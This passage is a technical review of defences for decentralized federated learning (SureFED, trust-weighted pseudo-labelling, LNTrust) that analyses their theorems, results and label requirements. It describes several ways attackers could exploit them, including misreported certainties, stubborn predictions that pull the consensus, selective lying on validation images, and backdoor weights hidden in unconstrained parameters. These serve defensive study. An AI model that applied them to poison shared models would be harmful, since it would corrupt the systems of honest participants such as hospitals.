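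When the client has enough data, this test can catch errors that entropy misses, because the local model has learned from the client's own labels. If a peer's labels for two classes are swapped, the weights for those classes in its output layer are swapped too, and a hospital with a different diagnostic rule would end up with different parameters.

The client then averages the accepted models, including its own social model if that passes too. For each parameter,

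$$\bar\theta_{i,k} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j \bar\theta_{j,k}/\bar\sigma_{j,k}^2}{\sum_j 1/\bar\sigma_{j,k}^2},$$

so models that are more certain about a parameter count for more. Finally comes a self-check, in which the client compares the new social model with its local one and resets any parameter outside the accepted range to its local value. The purpose is to recover from poisoning in early rounds, when the ranges are still wide. As printed, however, the self-check has little to do. If every model in the average lies within the range, the average does too, so the self-check can only change something when no model passes.

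The averaging formula also has a weakness, because each peer reports its own standard deviations $\bar\sigma_{j,k}$ and the acceptance test doesn't check them. Suppose ten models pass, nine with a standard deviation of 0.10 and one from an attacker that reports 0.01. The attacker gets 92% of the weight and can hold the parameter near 0.70 when the estimate from the client's own data is 0.50. The attacker never sees the local model, but it may receive the client's social model and get a good idea of the acceptance range from that. None of the six attacks in the experiments, as the paper describes them, exploits this weakness.

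### What the theorems require

Heydaribeni and colleagues prove their guarantees for linear regression, in which each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. All clients share the same true weights, but some clients may never observe some of the inputs. Without attackers, every client's squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of observations.

They then let attackers add a constant to every label of the compromised clients, and show that honest clients still learn the true weights at the same rate under three assumptions:

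- **Sufficiency:** the honest clients' data together cover every parameter.
- **Relaxed connectivity:** information can travel between any two honest clients over time, even if the network is sometimes disconnected.
- **Joint learning:** an honest client that communicates with a compromised one has data on at least one parameter that the compromised client is also learning.

In the proof, the compromised client settles on a wrong value while the honest client's standard deviation keeps shrinking, so the wrong value must eventually fall outside the range. This happens sooner for larger errors. If both clients are equally uncertain and $\kappa = 2$, the proof guarantees rejection, with high probability, once the error exceeds six standard deviations. For an error of 0.30, the standard deviation must therefore be below 0.05. A client whose standard deviation starts at 0.10 needs four times as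 much data to reach that level, and 400 times as much for an error of 0.03. The theorem assumes an endless stream of data, but the city hospital has 40 labelled scans.

A second theorem covers attackers that multiply randomly chosen parameters by a large number. It holds without joint learning, because a random choice is almost certain to hit a parameter that the client has data on. If the client has data on 1% of the parameters and the attacker alters 1,000, the chance that the attacker misses all the parameters the client has data on is about 1 in 23,000. An attacker that chooses deliberately could alter only the parameters on which the client has no data, which are also the ones for which it most needs peers.

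### Six attacks and four defences

The main experiments had 50 clients, 40% of them compromised, and used $\kappa = 2$. With MNIST and FEMNIST, which adds handwritten letters for a total of 62 classes, each client had one writer's images, so clients differed naturally in handwriting. This is feature skew, which the tests of entropy and vacuity scores mostly lacked. With CIFAR-10, each client received a random share of the images. Clients had an average of 101 training images for MNIST, 197 for FEMNIST and 2,560 for CIFAR-10, all labelled.

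Five of the attacks lower accuracy. They flip labels, flip bits in the parameters, multiply random parameters, add Gaussian noise, or shift parameters by small coordinated amounts (an attack called "A Little is Enough"). The remaining attack plants a backdoor. Heydaribeni and colleagues compared SureFED with the trimmed mean, with FLTrust, with clipping, which limits the size of updates, and with Zeno, which scores updates by how much they reduce the loss on clean labelled data. They also included BayP2PFL, a Bayesian method with no defence. The table gives the range of accuracies over the five attacks that lower accuracy, then the share of triggered images that got the attacker's label, all in percent:

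| Method | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, MNIST | Backdoor, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SureFED | 96 | 73 | 71 | 24 | 23 |
| Clipping | 80–94 | 22–67 | 14–70 | 100 | 79 |
| FLTrust | 10–96 | 54–68 | 62–70 | 100 | 79 |
| Trimmed mean | 10–96 | 2–73 | 10–71 | 100 | 64 |
| Zeno | 10–90 | 2–51 | 10–69 | 100 | 82 |
| No defence | 10–89 | 2–63 | 10–68 | 100 | 79 |

SureFED was as accurate under every attack as with no attackers. It resisted the backdoor much better than the other methods but didn't stop it completely. On FEMNIST, 23% of triggered images got the attacker's label, whereas about 2% would have if the triggers had no effect and predictions were spread evenly. Honest clients therefore probably accepted some compromised models.

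The comparison is partly confounded because SureFED used Bayesian networks, while the trimmed mean, clipping and Zeno used ordinary networks and a different optimiser. The trimmed mean's collapse under Gaussian noise is also surprising, because it discards extreme values and was given the number of clients to exclude.

It is also unclear how many honest peers a SureFED client accepts. By the proof's estimate, an honest peer's value for one parameter passes with probability 0.999 when $\kappa$ is about 4. The MNIST network has about 98,000 parameters, so around 98 would fail at that rate, and one failure is enough to reject the peer. Accuracy was still good in the experiments, which used a stricter $\kappa$, perhaps because all clients start from the same values and many parameters stay close together. The paper reports neither acceptance rates nor the accuracy of clients that train alone,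 so the unchanging 96% accuracy could come from careful filtering or from clients that ignore nearly all peers, although 101 images would normally be too few to reach 96% on MNIST.

### Can a client do without an honest majority?

Heydaribeni and colleagues claim that SureFED doesn't need most clients to be honest. This is true of the acceptance test itself, because each client compares a peer's model only with its own local model, so adding more bad peers doesn't make any one of them more likely to pass. Krum and the trimmed mean lack this property because they compare peers with one another.

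But the number of bad peers matters once some of them pass the check. If a client's range is wide enough to admit thirty poisoned models and five honest ones, and all have the same reported certainty, the poisoned models get 86% of the weight. The theorem also still requires enough honest clients to cover every parameter and pass information to one another.

The experimental support is narrow. In the main tests, 40% of clients were compromised, so the majority were honest. Heydaribeni and colleagues varied the percentage of compromised clients only for label flipping on MNIST, where SureFED's accuracy held up throughout. With label flipping on FEMNIST, accuracy stayed at 73% when they removed a fifth of the connections, changed the network over time, or compromised the clients with the best data.

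SureFED also has practical drawbacks. Each client must train two models, send two numbers per parameter, and have its own labels, and all clients must use the same architecture.

### Agreement with one's own predictions

In the prediction-sharing scheme of Fan and colleagues, which doesn't need a common architecture, the reference is the client's own predictions on the shared unlabelled examples. Client $i$ turns its measure of agreement with peer $j$, the entropy-weighted cosine similarity $\gamma_{ij}$, into a weight, and combines everyone's predictions into a pseudo-label:

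$$w_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_k \gamma_{ik}}, \qquad \psi_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f_j(x).$$

The client then trains on both its own labels and these pseudo-labels. As clients repeat the training and relabelling, their predictions on the shared examples converge to a consensus. The proof assumes that all clients would give the same input the same label, so it doesn't cover hospitals with different diagnostic rules. It also assumes that each model is flexible enough to fit its labels and pseudo-labels perfectly, and that every weight is positive. Under these assumptions, each round replaces every client's predictions with a weighted average, and repeated averaging removes the differences.

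For example, suppose client A keeps 90% of the weight for itself and gives B 10%, while B keeps 80% and gives A 20%. If these weights stayed fixed, the consensus would be two-thirds A's initial prediction and one-third B's. If A initially put the probability of a healthy scan at 90% and B put it at 30%, the theorem guarantees that they would agree, in this case on 70%, even if that prediction is wrong.

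Fan and colleagues also prove that a single low-quality client ends up with the least influence on the consensus if every other client trusts it least and its total trust is the lowest. This result assumes that the trust weights already identify the bad client. The convergence theorem also requires positive weights, so the bad client's influence never reaches zero.

A dishonest client could exploit this by never changing its predictions. Under the theorem's averaging model, if the other clients agree among themselves and each gives it 5% of the weight, they close 5% of the remaining gap to its predictions every round, and about 90% of the original gap after 45 rounds. Fan and colleagues assume honest communication and argue that a harmful consensus would conflict with honest clients' own labels. But if models can fit both their labels and any pseudo-labels, as the theorem assumes, there may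 be no conflict.

#### Results on skin lesions and photographs

On CIFAR-10 with two mislabelled clients, training alone gave 47.0% accuracy, so collaboration was worth over 12 points even with equal weights, about ten times the gain from trust weighting. The other datasets show a similar pattern. The skin-lesion images come from six hospitals, so the differences between those clients are real, and the score there is accuracy averaged over the eight types of lesion. All figures are percentages for the clients with good data:

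| Dataset | Training alone | Equal weights | Trust set once | Trust updated every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 17.8 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-100, some clients mislabelled | 17.1 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| Skin lesions | 24.8 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| Skin lesions, some clients mislabelled | 21.7 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.9 |

Updating the trust weights every round helped most when some clients had wrong labels. However, Fan and colleagues measured accuracy on the same shared examples that clients had trained on with pseudo-labels, so the results don't show how accurate the models would be on new images.

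#### When the client's own model is poor

A client whose model has learned nothing can't distinguish good peers from bad ones. If it gives (0.5, 0.5) for every scan, its cosine similarity is 0.78 with both a peer at (0.9, 0.1) and a peer at (0.1, 0.9). A model that swaps the two classes would therefore get the same trust as the honest version. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by having clients train alone for five rounds before they evaluate any peers.

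A client that is confidently wrong is worse off. Suppose it gives a diseased scan a 90% chance of being healthy. One peer makes the same mistake, and another correctly gives a 10% chance. If the client based its trust on scans like this, it would give itself and the mistaken peer 45% of the weight each, and the correct peer 10%. The pseudo-label would then be 82% healthy, compared with 63% under equal weights. Weighting examples by the client's own certainty makes this failure more likely, because confident mistakes get more weight than uncertain ones. Fan and colleagues justify that weighting by assuming that a client judges its peers better where it is confident.

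The client's model also stops being an independent reference after the first exchange, because it has then trained on pseudo-labels that its peers helped to produce. SureFED avoids this by keeping its local model separate. Setting the trust weights only once also avoids it, because the client calculates them before it learns from any peer.

### Weights fitted on labelled data

Labelled examples that the client has set aside provide a reference that doesn't depend on its own model. Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, use them to learn how much to trust each neighbour. Their method, LNTrust, also lets clients use different architectures. Each client first trains alone, then sends its validation images, without the labels, to its neighbours and receives class probabilities back. It describes each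 neighbour by six features:

- the neighbour's accuracy averaged equally over the classes;
- its accuracy weighted by how common each class is for the client;
- the overlap between the client's class mix and the mix of classes that the neighbour predicts on unlabelled data;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those two mixes;
- how evenly the neighbour's predictions are spread over the classes as a whole;
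- how many connections the neighbour has.

None of these is the entropy of individual predictions, so LNTrust doesn't test whether uncertainty would add anything to the labels. A small network $g_i$ turns the features $\phi_{ij}$ into a score, and the weights are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{g_i(\phi_{ij})}}{\sum_k e^{g_i(\phi_{ik})}}.$$

The client fits $g_i$ by minimising the log-loss of the weighted average of all the predictions on its validation labels. It uses the weights during training to make pseudo-labels from its neighbours' predictions, and after training when it gets the neighbours' predictions for each new input. If the neighbours are less accurate than the client on its validation set, the client reduces the effect of their pseudo-labels in proportion.

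#### The bound

Lanier and colleagues bound the expected log-loss $R$ of the combined prediction. With $m$ validation labels and $N$ candidates, including the client itself, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(\hat\alpha) \le \min_{\alpha} R(\alpha) + \xi + \frac{4}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The first term is the loss with the best possible weights, and $\xi$ is any shortfall in fitting. The loss treats every predicted probability below $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$, so it is at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for any single prediction. The dependence on $N$ and $m$ is useful because the penalty for considering more neighbours grows only with the square root of a logarithm.

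The bound gives no useful numerical guarantee at the scale of the experiments. With five candidates and 200 labels, the term containing $N$ is about $0.51/\epsilon$, which exceeds the largest possible loss for every $\epsilon$. It would take at least 381 labels to bring the term below that maximum. The proof also assumes the models are fixed before the client sees the validation data. But in LNTrust, the weights affect training and the client refits them on the same labels every ten rounds, so the final models aren't independent of those labels.

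#### What the neighbours added

The experiments used 50 clients with about 1,000 labelled images each. In the sparse networks, clients had about four neighbours on average, and the best-connected clients had larger models. EuroSAT contains satellite images, which Lanier and colleagues divided by region. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds:

| Setting | Training alone | Best rival that doesn't average parameters | LNTrust, own model only | LNTrust with neighbours |
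|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sparse | 79.1 | 79.5 | 82.9 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100, sparse | 55.0 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 61.5 |
| EuroSAT | 94.2 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, dense | 77.5 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

On CIFAR-100, almost all of the gain came from consulting neighbours at prediction time, since the client's own model was barely better than one trained alone. Most of the competing methods use only one model per client at prediction time, so the comparison partly reflects the benefit of combining several. In the dense network, where all clients had the same architecture, a method that averages parameters did even better, at 87.0%.

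In the sparse CIFAR-10 setting, LNTrust's accuracy rose from 82.2% with about 50 validation labels per client to 86.5% with about 200, then fell to 85.5% with about 300 because fewer labels were left for training. Without unlabelled data, it reached 84.2%. A simpler rule that weighted neighbours by their accuracy on each class reached 84.9%, while fitting a separate weight for every neighbour gave 81.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from measuring accuracy on labels, and the learned features added a little more.

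LNTrust's main drawback is the loss of privacy. Clients send images to their neighbours, both for testing and for every later prediction, which many hospitals couldn't do with patients' scans. Lanier and colleagues also assume neighbours answer truthfully. A dishonest neighbour that sees the same validation images every ten rounds could learn to recognise them, answer those correctly and lie about everything else. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Inference*, warn that systems which combine several models' predictions are vulnerable to even simple attacks. A client can avoid this selective lying by downloading the peer's model and testing it privately, because the model can't change between the test and its use.

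Checks against labelled data can also run during training. *Bant* (2025) weights each device by how much its gradient reduces the loss on a trial function, and is designed to defend against Byzantine devices.

### How many labels are enough?

If the client only wants to know a peer's accuracy, it can work out how many labels it needs without training anything. Let $A$ be the peer's true accuracy on the client's cases and $\hat A$ its accuracy on $m$ randomly chosen labelled ones. Hoeffding's inequality gives

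$$P\big(|\hat A - A| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.05, so $m \ge \ln(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, this requires 82 labels. With the city hospital's 40 labels, a peer's measured accuracy is within about 0.21 of its true accuracy at the same confidence.

The figure of 82 labels is cautious because it holds for any accuracy. For a peer that is 80% accurate, the usual normal approximation gives about 28. With 82 labels, a client can catch some serious attacks that entropy and vacuity miss. For example, if swapping two of six equally common classes lowers accuracy from 92% to about 61%, the 31-point gap is just wide enough to keep the two ±15-point intervals from overlapping.

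The client can reuse the same labels for every peer. To be 95% confident about all $J$ peers at once, it can divide the allowed 5% chance of error among them, which changes the requirement to $m \ge \ln(40J)/(2\varepsilon^2)$:

| Number of peers | Within 15 points | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 185 | 738 |
| 10 | 134 | 300 | 1,199 |
| 100 | 185 | 415 | 1,659 |
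| 1,000 | 236 | 530 | 2,120 |

Going from one peer to a hundred takes little more than twice as many labels, while halving the error takes four times as many. LNTrust's bound depends on the number of candidates in the same way. Even when every estimate is within 15 points of its true value, the peer that looks best could still be up to 30 points worse than the true best. This many labels is therefore enough to exclude terrible peers but not to rank good ones.

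In Shi and colleagues' ablation, a poorly labelled client had about 25 labels. With that many, it could estimate a single peer's accuracy only to within about 27 points, and UM-pFSSL clients compared many peers.

The calculation also requires that the labelled cases be a random sample of those the client will face, and that their labels be correct and not have been used to train the peer's model. Choosing peers on the same labels every round weakens the guarantee, because the client's model gradually fits those labels.

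Detecting a swap between rare classes takes many more labels. If the swapped classes each make up 2% of cases, overall accuracy falls by at most 4 points, and telling the two models apart with intervals of ±2 points takes over 4,600 labels. Measuring accuracy class by class would be more sensitive, but 82 random labels would include only one or two examples of each rare class.

### Why clean labels miss a backdoor

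A client's labeled examples can reveal a backdoor only if some of them contain the trigger, no matter how many there are. If one in 10,000 of the city hospital's scans contained it, a sample of 82 would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

Heydaribeni and colleagues confirmed this for Zeno in experiments. Zeno checks updates on clean labelled data, but the backdoor attack still had a 100% success rate on MNIST, while clean accuracy was still 96%. On FEMNIST the attack's success rate was 82%, slightly higher than with no defence.

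SureFED lowered the rate to 24% and 23%, possibly because it tests parameters as well as their effect on clean images. A backdoor has to change some parameters, and the client may have enough data to detect the change. But attackers usually choose triggers that don't occur in clean data, so the local model has little evidence about the parameters they affect. Suppose the model is linear and one corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in all the hospital's scans. The scans contain no information about that pixel's weight, so the weight's standard deviation stays at its initial value and the accepted range never narrows. The saboteur can put a large weight there, and the hospital will accept it. This is harder in image networks that apply the same filters across the whole picture, because ordinary scans also constrain those filters.
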